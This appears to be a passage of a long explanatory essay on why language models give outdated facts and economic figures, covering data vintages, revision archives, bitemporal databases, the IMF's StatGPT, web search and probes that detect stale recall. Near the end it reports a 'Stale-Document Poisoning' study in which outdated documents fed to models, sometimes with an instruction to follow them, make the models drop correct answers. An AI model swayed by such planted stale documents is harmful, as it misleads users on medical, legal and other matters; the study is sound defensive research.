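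The researchers also gave the same questions to pairs of models with different cutoffs, choosing facts that had changed between the two dates. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher score in at least 97.5 percent of cases. Each model had its own probe, trained on labels that depended on that model's cutoff, so this result shows that the scores follow the cutoff but not how they do so. The probes worked less well on facts that rarely appear near a date in a large public collection of training text, with an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.95 for the facts with the most dated mentions.

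### Why confidence is a poor guide to age

Many methods for catching hallucinations look for signs of uncertainty in a model's output. *Token entropy* measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next words. *Semantic entropy* measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers the same question several times. Elbadry and colleagues tested eleven methods based on uncertainty, correctness or consistency, and their average AUROC for detecting changed facts was between 0.49 and 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

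Models often give outdated names with confidence. On average, 31 percent of stale-recall answers had lower entropy than the median correct answer. Asking again doesn't reveal the error either, because the model keeps giving the same outdated name. By contrast, a second run was enough to show that something was wrong with Llama's growth rates for 1973.

The difference matters in practice when a system can check only some of its answers. Elbadry and colleagues simulated a system that looks up one answer in five, choosing those with the highest scores. The table shows the share of outdated facts each method caught.

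| How the system chose what to check | Outdated facts caught |
|---|---|
| At random | 20% |
| Semantic entropy | 24% |
| Probe trained on correctness | 29% |
| Entropy of the first token | 45% |
| How often the fact changed before the cutoff | 49% |
| Probe trained on changed facts | 63% |

The gain in overall accuracy was smaller. Accuracy was 76.5 percent with the changed-fact probe, 73.0 percent with first-token entropy and 71.7 percent with random checks. The simulation also replaced every checked answer with the right one, which a real search wouldn't always find. A record of past changes, which needs no access to the model's internals, caught more outdated facts than any of the confidence methods.

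These models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and it isn't known whether the probes would work as well on much larger ones. People who use a commercial model through its provider usually can't see its hidden states.

Whether results for office-holders apply to statistics is harder to judge. When Pennsylvania gets a new governor, the record of the old one's term stays the same, whereas when the Bureau of Labor Statistics revises its March 2025 figure, the value for that same month changes. Elbadry and colleagues extended the test to 18 kinds of fact, and probes trained on 17 of them averaged 0.82 on the one left out. But every answer was a person, an organization or a title, not a number, so the results only indirectly support treating revised statistics this way.

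### The reader is misled either way

Learning where a wrong answer came from doesn't help someone who acts on it. The German landlord who rejects a valid email loses his case whether the chatbot recalled the old rule or invented one.

Some evidence from Elbadry and colleagues strengthens this objection. They measured how much each layer's main processing block, which supplies much of a model's factual recall, pushed the model toward its answer. The pattern was nearly the same for outdated and invented answers, with correlations between 0.82 and 1.00. A probe can find the difference in the hidden state, but very little of it reaches the output, so the reader sees a plausible name in both cases.

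A defender can accept all this and reply that the classification is mainly for whoever has to repair the system. A developer who sees 400 wrong answers needs to know whether to supply newer data or to train the model to decline. The classification can also help a reader who checks a payroll figure, who can trace an outdated one to a dated release and then find the later releases, but will find no release behind an invented one.

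That doesn't make outdated answers less harmful. The reply is a reason to record the two faults separately, but not to give outdated answers a better mark.

### When the newer fact was in the training text

The second objection is to the definition. If a model's training text included both the old fact and the new one, giving the old one isn't a faithful report of what the model learned.

In *When Facts Change*, Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025) designed a test called evolveQA around this situation. They searched dated announcements from Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and disease outbreak reports from the World Health Organization (WHO) for details that had changed over time, such as the number of regions offering a product. They fitted the answer key to each model's cutoff, so that the newest answer was one the model could have learned. Of the twelve models, GPT-5-mini gave the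 most current answers in all three areas. The table shows its results in percent, and the last column gives its accuracy on facts that hadn't changed.

| Source | Current | Outdated | Otherwise wrong | Accuracy on unchanged facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29.6 | 42.9 | 27.4 | 55.4 |
| Microsoft | 29.5 | 45.3 | 25.3 | 49.8 |
| WHO | 50.6 | 30.8 | 18.6 | 71.4 |

Most of the models gave outdated answers more often than other wrong answers, the reverse of what Elbadry and colleagues found. The two tests differ in models, topics and scoring, so neither ratio is likely to hold generally.

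Nakshatri and colleagues then turned the questions that had drawn an outdated answer into multiple-choice ones. The models picked the current answer 32 percent of the time for the WHO reports, 41 percent for Microsoft and 45 percent for Amazon. Some of those correct answers were lucky guesses from the list. When the options included an outdated answer, accuracy fell, by about 15 points for GPT-4.1-mini on the Amazon questions.

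Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, used a stricter test that doesn't show the model a list. They collected 8,746 handovers of posts such as head of state, chief executive and head coach, and compared the probabilities that four small open models assigned to the old and new holders. A case counts as a conflict when two conditions hold:

P(old | question) > P(new | question)
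P(new | question with date) > P(old | question with date)

The first means that the model favors the old holder by default, and the second means that adding a date reverses the preference. They averaged the log probability over the pieces of each name to avoid penalizing long names. They excluded cases where the new holder's score stayed very low even with a date, since the model may never have learned that name. Of the remaining cases, 4.1 to 10.3 percent were conflicts.

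That share is small, and it doesn't estimate how often users would meet the problem, because the sample includes only posts that changed hands. But it shows that a model can give an outdated answer even when it has learned the newer one. In these conflict cases, putting a phrase such as "In 2024:" before the question got the model to name the newer holder 61 to 81 percent of the time. Telling the model to give the most up-to-date answer did so only 15 to 42 percent of the time.

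To find where the preference arises, Hossain and colleagues ran the question with and without a date, then copied the hidden state of one layer from the dated run into the undated one. At the most effective layer, this switched the answer to the newer holder in 72 to 85 percent of conflict cases. But they couldn't build a reliable detector for such conflicts, as their probe scored only between 0.47 and 0.66. Elbadry and colleagues trained a successful probe, but it detects facts that changed after the cutoff, so it doesn't solve this problem.

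Larger and newer models also favor old answers. *ViAdminShift* tested 67 models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, on Vietnam's 2025 reform, which cut the number of provinces from 63 to 34. When the question named the reform, twenty models gave the new province for at least half of a set of old addresses, the test's threshold for knowing about the reform. When the question mentioned neither the reform nor a date, fourteen of those twenty gave the new province alone at most 11 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 41 right out of 80.

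The effect of adding a date depends on what the date is and where it goes. In *ViAdminShift*, starting the question with "as of" and a month after the reform raised some models to 100 percent. For most models, the same date worked less well in the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation. Nakshatri and colleagues found that giving the current date mostly didn't help, but according to *ViAdminShift*, the date they gave was earlier than the models' cutoffs. Such a date is a weaker cue to use the newest information.

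Bang and colleagues' definition is consistent with these results only because it counts support from any part of the training data. An old province name is in the training text, so it isn't a hallucination, even when the model has also learned about the reform. This separates outdated answers from invented ones but puts two different faults under one label. Hossain and colleagues call one a *gap*, where the newer fact is missing, and the other a *preference*, where the model has the newer fact but favors the older one. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* similarly distinguishes knowledge that a model gives under only some wordings of a question from knowledge that no wording brings out. Newer data will fill a gap, while a better-worded question may be enough to overcome a preference.

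The view's main argument, that faults with different causes need different fixes, is sound, but it needs more than two categories. Even then, some figures may be hard to classify, since an estimate that blended two vintages of the data would match neither.

If a model with a December 2025 cutoff gives 228,000 for US job growth in March 2025, a developer could ask again with "as of December 2025" at the start. An answer of 120,000, the official figure by then, would point to a preference for the older figure. If the model still gave 228,000, it might lack the revised figure or just have a stronger preference for the older one, and the developer would have to try other wordings. None of these experiments tested this on a revised statistic.

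## The view that the fault is a missing date

If someone asks how many jobs the US added in March 2025 and a chatbot answers "228,000", it contradicts the current official table. The same number would be right, and would still be right after the next revision, if the chatbot said "the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported 228,000 in April 2025". This suggests that the fault in the first answer is a missing date.

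On this view, a sentence like "growth was 2.1 percent" is incomplete until it includes a reference period and a vintage. Without them, listeners usually assume the latest period and the latest data, so they can come away with a false belief even if the speaker copied the number correctly.

The St. Louis Fed's *ALFRED*, a help page for the bank's archive of past data, uses the example of US unemployment in January 1990. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported it as 5.3 percent on 2 February 1990 and revised it to 5.4 percent on 8 March 1996. The two figures contradict each other when stated without release dates, but with those dates, both are accurate reports of what BLS published. Dating can't fix an invented number in this way, because the number was never released.

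A date can make an old figure true without making it useful. According to The FRED Blog's *What can ALFRED do for you?*, the 6 January 2021 release of the Economic Policy Uncertainty Index contained a 300 percent spike, an error that the publisher corrected the next day. A model could report that spike accurately, with its date, and leave the reader worse informed. So this view also needs a rule for choosing which vintage to report. The date does help the reader notice a bad choice. If the chatbot had told the German landlord that the rule it gave him was the one in force in 2024, he would have known what to check.

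### Where the idea comes from

Economists ran into the problem when they tested forecasting models. A researcher who uses today's GDP series to check how well a model would have forecast 1975 is giving the model figures that nobody had in 1975.

Croushore and Stark (2001), in *A real-time data set for macroeconomists*, described a remedy they had built at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. For the middle of every quarter since November 1965, they reconstructed the data that a reader could have found in print on that day. The August 1968 vintage, for example, has output from the first quarter of 1947 to the second quarter of 1968 and nothing published later. Collecting the data took eight years and the help of many student interns. Missing dates were a problem long before chatbots, and they made this work harder because old publications often printed a revised number without indicating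 when the revision had become available.

The St. Louis Fed launched ALFRED in 2006 as the archival counterpart of FRED, its main database. The bank's *Download Data Help* lists three ways to get a series: by vintage date, by the period when each value was current, or as first releases only. The Philadelphia Fed's *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* now offers the first, second and third releases of selected series separately, along with the complete history of each vintage.

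In 2011, a decade after the first data set, Croushore surveyed the research that had grown up around such archives. Kuang (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty with Revised Economic Data*, cites that survey, the original paper and others for the point that it matters both what information a forecaster had on the day and which release the evaluator compares the forecast with.

### No single vintage suits every purpose

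The newest vintage is the right one for most people. The St. Louis Fed's *FRED versus ALFRED* explains that most users want the most accurate information now available about the past, so the bank's data service returns the latest version of the data unless the user asks for the version from another date.

The choice is less obvious for someone scoring a forecast. Croushore and Stark used a simple statistical model, which predicts growth from its last four quarters, to forecast average US output growth over the following year. They made two forecasts each quarter from November 1965, one with the data available at the time and one with revised data from August 1999. Then they scored the forecasts against three versions of actual growth. The figures are root-mean-square errors in percentage points, an average miss that counts large misses more heavily.

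| Values treated as what happened | Error with data of the time | Error with revised data |
|---|---|---|
| August 1999 vintage | 2.38 | 2.40 |
| Values one year after the forecast period | 2.67 | 2.70 |
| Last vintage before the next comprehensive revision | 2.80 | 2.85 |

Switching the model's inputs changed the error by at most 0.05, and none of those differences was statistically significant. Comparing the same forecasts with different outcome values changed it by about 0.4. Croushore and Stark regard all three choices as sensible. One could argue for using values from soon after the forecast, because forecasters shouldn't have to foresee changes in how the government defines GDP. One could also hold them responsible for everything up to the next comprehensive revision.

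Researchers still can't ignore the inputs, even though their effect is small. Differences were larger over some five-year periods, and Stark and Croushore later warned in *Forecasting with a Real-time Data Set for Macroeconomists* (2002) that forecast errors can look deceptively low when researchers use the latest data.

The organizers of a forecasting contest or a prediction market, where people bet on future events, have to specify in the rules which release of a figure will count before anyone bets. Suppose a market had taken bets on whether the US would lose jobs in September 2017, a month with two hurricanes. The first release showed a loss of 33,000 jobs, but the second and third showed gains of as many as 38,000, so the winning side would have depended on which release the market used. The first release is convenient because it arrives soon and remains a fixed record of what the agency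 first published. But using it rewards people for predicting the agency's early errors as well as the economy.

### Judging interest-rate decisions on the data of the day

The choice of vintage can also reverse a historical judgment. In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a formula for the federal funds rate, the overnight lending rate that the US Federal Reserve steers:

R = 1 + 1.5π + 0.5g

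Here π is inflation over the previous four quarters and g is the output gap, the percentage by which the economy's output is above or below its estimated potential. With inflation at 2 percent and no gap, the formula gives a rate of 4 percent. It matched the actual rate from 1987 to 1992 surprisingly well, and people began using it to judge whether policy was too loose or too tight.

That match used figures that the Fed didn't have when it set the rates. In *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, Orphanides (1997) recalculated the formula for those six years using the forecasts that Federal Reserve staff had written before each February, May, August and November meeting. The Fed releases these forecasts after five years.

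The difference between the two versions of the formula had a standard deviation of 0.58 percentage points and reached nearly 2 points at its largest. The staff's estimates of the output gap averaged −1.25 percent, compared with −0.23 percent in the data from November 1994. Since the formula multiplies the gap by 0.5, using the staff's estimates lowers the recommended rate by about half a point. The formula also tracked the actual rate less well with the data of the time, and always guessing that the rate would stay the same would have been more accurate.

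Throughout 1992, the Fed's interest rate was above the formula's on the data available at the time, but below it on revised data. Some observers attributed the low rate in the revised comparison to "financial headwinds", special difficulties that they thought had justified lower rates. They were explaining a gap in the opposite direction from the one in the data officials had. The recovery had looked considerably weaker to officials than it does in later data. The recession had ended in March 1991, but the committee that dates US recessions didn't announce this until December 1992.

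Revisions explain only part of the difference. The staff were also forecasting a quarter that hadn't ended, and their measure of output had a different definition and price base. But Orphanides found that the estimates kept changing after the official figures came out. Four quarters on, the changes in the recommended rate had a standard deviation of 0.67 points. The sample of 24 quarters is enough to show that the choice of data matters, but too small to establish exactly how the Fed made its decisions.

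In the version published in 2001, Orphanides concludes that policy rules fitted to revised data give misleading descriptions of past policy, and that the information available at the time is essential for this kind of analysis. Researchers using later data had blamed the high inflation of the 1970s on the Fed's weak response to expected inflation. In another paper, *Monetary Policy Rules, Macroeconomic Stability and Inflation* (2001), Orphanides used the information available from 1966 to 1995 and found a strong response to inflation forecasts both before and after Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979.

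A chatbot explaining why the Fed set the rate it did in 1992 needs the figures officials had at the time, but to say how strong the recovery was that year, it needs the newest figures. If it gives today's figures as the officials' reasons, the explanation can be wrong even when every number matches the current table.

*Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* also relies on old vintages, and its recession signals came on average about three months after a recession began. The paper cites earlier work in which some recessions appeared or disappeared as the GDP estimates changed.

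### A forecast of two dated values

Most forecasts have a single target, "growth next quarter", as though it had one value. Ahmed (2026), in *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions*, proposes a system called VINTAGE-TS that has two. It adapts a time-series foundation model, which developers train on many series of numbers much as they train a language model on text. For the next period t, the system predicts the first print and the value in force a fixed number of days later, 180 by default. If r is the day of the first release, the two targets and the revision between them are

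F = y(t, r)
M = y(t, r + 180)
D = M − F

Ahmed treats neither F nor M as the final truth. US job growth in March 2025 shows why that is sensible. F is 228,000, M is 120,000 (the official figure 180 days after the first release), and D is −108,000. If the waiting time were 365 days, M would be 67,000. The waiting time is a convention, and stating it makes clear which number the forecast is about.

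The system predicts the two values jointly because the uncertainty of the revision depends on how they move together:

Var(D) = Var(M) + Var(F) − 2 Cov(F, M)

If a surprisingly high first published figure usually comes with a high later value, the two have positive covariance, and the revision is less uncertain than it would be if they were unrelated. Forecasting them independently would overstate that uncertainty.

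Ahmed has tested the idea only on artificial data and hasn't yet run the foundation model. In one test of a simpler model, Ahmed replaced the figures available on each forecast date with later revisions. The average error for the value 180 days later fell from 0.748 to 0.671, a difference that could be due to chance, but the error for the first print rose from 0.979 to 1.173. The later revisions had removed traces of the early reporting errors, which help to predict the next first print. So the newest data aren't always the best input, even for a forecast. But adding revision histories as an input didn't help either. Over five sets of series, a simple model that used them had an average error of 1.231 for the later value, compared with 1.007 for the same kind of model without them.

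Kuang's method has a similar aim and has been through a test on real figures. It starts from an institution's existing forecast of a first release and turns it into a range for a named later release:

later value = forecast + error in forecasting the first release + revision

Across four US inflation series, two versions of the method each covered 124 of 134 later values. An established benchmark covered the same number with wider ranges. Kuang says revisions create uncertainty that lasts beyond the first publication, and a reader can't tell from a release date alone how much of that uncertainty is left.

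### The labels that agencies use

Statistical agencies already label their figures. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, publishes an advance, a second and a third estimate for each quarter. These names give the order of the releases, but readers can easily mistake "third" for "last". BEA also carries out comprehensive updates, eight between 1991 and 2023 according to The FRED Blog. A 2011 update increased the estimated contraction of 2007–2009 from 4.1 to 5.1 percent, long after the third estimates for those quarters.

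BLS labels its first two payroll estimates for a month as preliminary and drops the label with the third. The third estimate for March 2025, 120,000, therefore had no label even after BLS had announced the upcoming downward benchmark revision. A model that relied on the label would have presented the figure as final even though BLS expected to change it.

A published revision calendar is more useful here than a mark on the figure. BLS makes its benchmark revision every February, so anyone quoting a payroll figure from the past year can say which month it is due to change, even without knowing by how much.

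Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, attaches letters to individual values, such as "p" for provisional and "r" for revised. An "r" shows that the value has changed but doesn't give the old value or the date of the change. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) can label the whole dataset instead. Britain's growth rates for 1973 appear in a dataset called "GDP first quarterly estimate", though they have been revised over half a century. The title describes the release that updates the dataset, but a model could easily think it describes every number inside.

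A published revision history solves most of this, because a reader can look up each value with its date. But The FRED Blog notes that not all agencies keep earlier vintages on their websites. ALFRED fills many of the gaps, though its record of most series begins only when the St. Louis Fed added them to FRED, so the earliest archived value may already have been revised. Ahmed's software labels that value "first archived" and requires a check of each series before anyone treats the value as a first print.

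People also tend to drop these labels when they copy the number. A reporter who writes that employers added 228,000 jobs has no table column for the "preliminary" mark and often leaves it out, so it is missing from the text a language model learns from.

### Two dates for every fact

In the 1980s, database designers worked out how to keep such dates. *A Taxonomy of Time in Databases* (Snodgrass and Ahn, 1985) separated *valid time*, when a fact holds in the world, from *transaction time*, when the database contains it. In the paper's example, a university promotes an associate professor to full professor on 1 December 1982, but a clerk doesn't enter the promotion until 15 December. The table shows what someone asking years later about her rank on 10 December could learn from each of four kinds of database.

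| Kind of database | Dates it keeps | Result for 10 December 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Static | None | Only her present rank |
| Rollback | When entered | Associate, as the records stood that day |
| Historical | When true | Full, as the university now knows |
| Temporal | Both | Full, though the records had "associate" until 15 December |

The historical database gives the right rank, but it doesn't show that its records were wrong for two weeks. Nobody could use it to explain why the payroll office paid her the old salary that month, because the explanation requires both dates. Snodgrass's encyclopedia entry *Temporal Databases* calls a database that keeps both dates *bitemporal* and names econometrics among the fields that need to handle time in their data. Users of such a database only add rows, so a correction doesn't erase the earlier record.

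Economic archives work on the same principle. The St. Louis Fed's *Real-Time Periods* explains that every observation in the bank's service has a period during which it was the known value, as well as the month or quarter it describes. The record for one month of US job growth has four rows:

| Month described | Jobs added | Current from | Replaced in |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 228,000 | April 2025 | May 2025 |
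| March 2025 | 185,000 | May 2025 | June 2025 |
| March 2025 | 120,000 | June 2025 | February 2026 |
| March 2025 | 67,000 | February 2026 | – |

The valid time in the first column is the same in every row. When Germany changed its tenancy rule, the new version got its own valid time, but a payroll revision changes only what is on record for the same period. This is why revised statistics were hard to reconcile with the view that an outdated answer is simply wrong.

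The parallel with the professor is imperfect because her promotion took place on a definite day and the later record of it is correct, whereas BLS's later record is a better estimate that may change again.

### Dates in short answers

The obvious objection is that a paragraph giving a reference period, release date and publisher for every figure would be very hard to read. Someone who asks a chatbot how many jobs the US added in March 2025 wants a number and may not care which release it came from.

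The full set is rarely necessary. "67,000, in the February 2026 data" is only five words longer than the bare number, and one date can cover a whole table if all its figures come from the same release. Some series hardly need a vintage. Croushore and Stark note that interest rates are never revised, and that the US consumer price index changes only when statisticians update the seasonal adjustment or the base year. A model could leave out the vintage for those and keep it for payrolls and GDP.

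Leaving out the date where it matters can also make a calculation wrong. Suppose someone asks how much monthly job growth slowed between March and June 2025, and a model combines the first published figure for March, 228,000, with the latest figure for June, −20,000. It reports a slowdown of 248,000. The February 2026 vintage has 67,000 for March and −20,000 for June, a slowdown of 87,000, and none of the earlier releases shows a slowdown close to 248,000. Ahmed's rule is that both numbers in a change must come from the same vintage, which a model can't follow unless it keeps track of the dates.

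### Dates on misremembered numbers

A more serious objection is that a date makes a wrong number look researched. "BLS reported in May 2025 that employers had added 228,000 jobs in March" sounds as though the speaker checked the release, but the figure in the May release was 185,000. A model that produces numbers from memory can also produce dates from memory, and models are poor at remembering which vintage a figure belongs to, so requiring dates would turn vague errors into specific false claims.

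Defenders can reply that a date makes the error easier to catch. An undated 228,000 matches a real release, so a checker who finds it in the archive can't tell whether the model misremembered anything. If the claim has a date, one lookup settles it. That is a good reason for developers and graders to want dates, but it doesn't help ordinary readers much, because most won't check and may trust the answer more because of the date.

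A better reply is to limit where the date may come from. A system that has fetched a figure from a release can copy the release date along with the number. It must copy the date of the data, because only that date identifies the vintage. FRED's copy of the British series was updated in 2026, the ONS page that misled ChatGPT had stopped in 2018, and the day a system reads either page is a third date.

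A model answering from memory has no release to copy a date from. Its knowledge cutoff can't replace that date, because it only limits how new the figure can be. If a model with a December 2025 cutoff recalls 228,000 and adds "as of December 2025", the incomplete answer becomes false, because the official figure by then was 120,000. The model could accurately add only that the number comes from data published *no later than* December 2025 and that BLS may have revised it before or after then.

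## The view that models should look figures up

Some official statisticians think that models shouldn't give economic figures from memory at all. They think a model should instead work out what the user wants, query an official database and pass on the value it returns.

In *StatGPT*, Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) make this case for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), whose statistics department has developed a system of the same name. They grant that general chatbots are good at summarizing text, but write that with official statistics such tools "frequently provide dangerously 'reasonable' but incorrect figures". Few readers would question a claim that the German economy grew 0.4 percent last year when the official figure is 0.0, though they would disbelieve a figure of 40 percent.

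In *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT*, Tebrake (2025) describes a prompt for a debt figure that produced 117.1. This matches neither the gross debt figure (123.256) nor the net debt figure (97.594) in the October 2024 issue of the *World Economic Outlook*, the IMF's main report on the world economy. Tebrake's "biggest fear" is that people will get their data this way because it is so easy, and will ignore the disclaimer because the results look plausible.

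### The IMF's test of ChatGPT

Tebrake and colleagues' main evidence is a test in which they asked ChatGPT for a table of growth rates for the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, from 2018 to 2025. They told it to take the data from the latest issue of the *World Economic Outlook*, and they entered the prompt 25 times in three settings. The economics blog Conversable Economist quotes the prompt in full.

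| Setting | Prompts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| All in one conversation | 10 | 34% |
| Each in a separate conversation | 10 | 17% |
| One conversation, with the latest report loaded | 5 | 14% |

Each table should have had 56 growth rates, one for each of seven countries in each of eight years. If the testers had marked whole tables right or wrong, a score based on ten tables would have been a multiple of 10 percent. They must therefore have marked something smaller, such as single growth rates or a country's whole row.

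The differences between the settings may not mean much. In a single conversation, the model sees its earlier tables when it writes later ones, so one good table early on can improve all the rest. Ten prompts therefore amount to little more than one trial, and five are an even smaller sample. ChatGPT has also changed models several times, so results published in March 2026 are a poor guide to the accuracy of the newest ones. But all three scores are so low that the case for an alternative doesn't depend on which setting did best.

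Unlike most questions about growth, this prompt specified which issue the figure should come from, so a growth rate from the previous issue was wrong even if it had been the IMF's official estimate six months earlier. The percentages don't separate such outdated values from invented ones.

The last row is the most surprising because ChatGPT had the right document and still got most of the figures wrong. A long report has many similar tables, so the model must find the right one, pick the right row and column, and then write out each digit as it would any other text. Data Stewards' *Research Radar StatGPT and the Fourth Wave of Open Data*, a commentary on the IMF's work by Stefaan Verhulst and Adam Zable, argues that static tables and spreadsheets, designed for human readers, make it harder for AI systems to retrieve official values. A database query avoids this difficulty because an ordinary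 program reads the cell. Giving a model the right report is therefore a much weaker remedy than the one Tebrake and colleagues propose.

### One query, step by step

StatGPT's *CLAUDE.md*, a guide to the system's code, divides a data query into six steps. The databases StatGPT searches follow a standard called SDMX (Statistical Data and Metadata eXchange), which gives every value an address of codes for the country, indicator, period and so on. For a question about German growth, the steps would be roughly as follows.

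| Step | "How fast did Germany's economy grow in 2024?" |
|---|---|
| Put the question in a standard form | Economic growth, Germany, 2024 |
| Pick out countries and periods | Germany; 2024 |
| Choose an indicator | Real GDP, annual percentage change |
| Choose a dataset | *World Economic Outlook* |
| Check that the data exist | There is a value for Germany in 2024 |
| Run the query and format the result | 0.0 percent |

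The value in the last row is the one on Tebrake's slides. The language model helps to interpret the question and choose the indicator, but the database supplies the 0.0. Leaving aside lucky accidents, the chance of a right answer is the product of two others:

P(right answer) = P(right query) × P(right value | right query)

A model answering from memory can fail at either point. StatGPT brings the second factor close to 1, but the first still depends on the model. Tebrake and colleagues' promise of the exact published figure "every time" therefore holds only for the second factor.

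The fifth step has no counterpart in a model's memory. If the database has no value for a period, the query returns nothing, and the system can report that no figure exists.

A single query covering several months also normally returns figures from the same vintage, so a comparison between them won't mix a first published figure with a later one.

However, none of the six steps selects a vintage. A query without one returns whatever the database holds that day, which is usually the newest estimate and usually what the user wants. But a user might ask, "What was the IMF's October 2024 estimate of German growth in 2024?" That question contains two dates, and a system that looks only for countries and periods could drop the first or mistake it for the period. The vintage also matters in Tebrake's debt example. The talk took place on 15 May 2025, three weeks after the IMF had published its April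 2025 issue, so a query for the latest figures might not have returned the October values on the slide.

Whether a better query could request the older figure depends mostly on the database. The St. Louis Fed's data service accepts a vintage date, but Eurostat's doesn't keep old data, according to the European Commission's *API FAQ*, a help page for Eurostat's API (the channel through which programs request data). Users can download every version of the code lists and other structures, but each dataset always has the version number 1.0. The same query can therefore return different values before and after a revision, even though the version number stays the same.

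The word "version" can mislead programmers here. In sdmxdata, a package for the programming language R, the "version" setting defaults to "latest". It refers to the version of the dataflow (the dataset's definition), so it doesn't offer a way to get the figures as they stood on an earlier date. A system that queries such a database can at least save each value with the date of the query. It could then answer questions about the vintages it had saved, but not earlier ones.

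### A real number for the wrong question

Tebrake's slides list what the request "I would like some economic growth and inflation indicators for the G7 countries" might refer to. They give twenty possible sources, from the OECD to the British and Italian statistical offices, and eleven kinds of data. For US consumer prices alone, these include a standard index, a chained version of it and the price index for personal consumption.

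Verhulst and Zable warn that a system with poor descriptions of its data can return the wrong series, unit or period, for instance by treating "inflation" as whichever indicator is easiest to find. The user then gets an official number from the newest vintage, with a source and a date, but not the one they asked for. This mistake is harder to catch than an invented figure because anyone who checks the number against the database will find a match.

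Tebrake argues that there are no hallucinations because "you are generating a query that you control". That is right about invented values, and control also helps somewhat with other errors. A system can display the query, so a user who wanted net debt can see that the query was for gross debt. A figure from memory has no such record. But this only works if the answer includes the full name of the series and the user knows enough to notice the wrong one.

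Tebrake and colleagues ask statistical agencies for open APIs, better descriptions of their data and stronger rules for managing that data. The organizations that sponsor SDMX have announced a "Global Trusted Data Commons" to make official statistics easier for AI systems to find and read. Better descriptions should help models choose the right series, but they won't help someone who needs an earlier vintage unless agencies also keep old values, which Eurostat's service does not do.

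StatGPT's main program can search publications and the web as well as databases, so a number in an answer can still come from a page of prose.

### When the lookup is a web search

General chatbots mostly look things up by searching the web. The World Bank notes that AI applications often take official data from news stories, publications and other secondary sources, so the figures may not be the latest estimates. The OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026) describes how a reference period or a revision footnote can be lost as a figure passes from the agency to the user.

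The OECD adds that AI systems have no built-in way to detect whether a source has been revised or withdrawn. Its evidence concerns research articles rather than statistics. Mike Thelwall and colleagues asked ChatGPT to assess 217 retracted articles thirty times each, and none of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction.

Web search works well for brand-new figures. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, four models with web search estimated sixteen US indicators every hour until each official release. As a check, the researchers let them continue for five days after the release, and the answers jumped to the official value. This is the easiest case for a search, because a new inflation or jobs figure is widely reported and no earlier official value competes with it. The prompts also specified the indicator's title, its unit and how to calculate growth, so the models didn't have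 to choose a series.

The same experiment shows a risk that a database query avoids. GPT-5's estimate of US consumer price inflation for March 2026 stayed around 2.7 percent through early April, then rose to about 3 percent on 8 April, two days before the official release, and remained close to the official figure. The researchers had asked for an estimate, but a chatbot user who asked for March inflation on 9 April and read "3 percent" could easily take it for an official figure. A query to the official database would have found no value for March, because none had been published yet.

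Revised figures are harder to find than the originals. A search for "jobs added March 2025" matches the title of the April 2025 page from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) almost word for word, but the current figure of 67,000 appeared in a release about January 2026.

Search systems have trouble even finding documents about the right period. *TEMPO* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve of them on 1,730 questions from the Stack Exchange forums, many of which needed evidence from more than one period. The passages they searched included decoys that were on the right topic but didn't cover the periods in the question. On a scale where 100 means that all the relevant documents are at the top of the results, the best system averaged 32.0 across thirteen subjects and 27.8 on the 83 economics questions, where traditional keyword search scored 5.8.

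For each question, Abdallah and colleagues also measured what share of the needed periods the top ten results covered. The best system reached 71.4 percent, so it often found nothing for one side of a before-and-after comparison. These systems ranked documents in a single pass, and a chatbot that can search again would probably do better. But two vintages of the same payroll figure are usually harder to tell apart than documents about 1973 and 2023, because they differ by little more than a number.

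### Old documents that override right answers

An outdated page can make a model's answer worse. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) gave outdated documents to models that already had the right answer. They collected 317 cases in which official guidance or rules had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One such change came in 2024, when the US Supreme Court ended a forty-year-old doctrine under which judges deferred to federal agencies.

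The researchers first asked each question without any document and dropped those the model got wrong. They then asked the rest again with a sentence from an outdated source, labelled with its year. Llama-3.1-8B got 30 percent of the medical questions wrong and Qwen2.5-7B got 37 percent wrong. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they had learned, the shares rose to 66 and 75 percent.

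The table shows the percentage of right answers that models lost in each field when told to follow the document. The GPT-5.5 figures come from a separate stress test, which probably used the same instruction. Outside medicine, they are based on only 15 to 46 questions per field.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76 | 62 | 35 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85 | 61 | 25 | 41 |
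| Llama-3.1-8B | 66 | 20 | 29 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91 | 35 | 17 | 41 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89 | 26 | 11 | 13 |

A model told to follow a document may only be obeying when it does so. The figures without the instruction are therefore the fairer measure of the model's own judgment. They are lower, but the two smaller models still lost between 15 and 44 percent of their right answers across the four fields. Developers also have a good reason to give such an instruction, since a fetched document is usually newer than the model's training text.

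Up-to-date documents had an equally strong effect in the other direction. In medicine, models given these documents corrected 97 to 100 percent of the answers they had got wrong from memory and kept all the right ones. Retrieval is useful because models readily follow the documents they are given, but outdated documents are harmful for the same reason. The accuracy of an answer therefore depends almost entirely on which document the search finds.

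Ahmed and colleagues didn't test economic figures. The effect might well be larger for those, because a model that has learned a medical guideline from hundreds of articles can check an old document against what it learned, but its memory of a particular month's job growth is often weak. In the Market Research Society's test on 1973, ChatGPT simply gave the figures from the old series it had found.

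### Why a date on the page isn't enough

The documents in these experiments were dated, so the models could have worked out that the documents were old. To see whether models use such dates, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 of the changes and showed each model the same old document twice, once with the question set on a day when the old rule still applied and once with it set on a day after the rule was replaced. A model that used the dates properly would give the old answer the first time and the new one the second.

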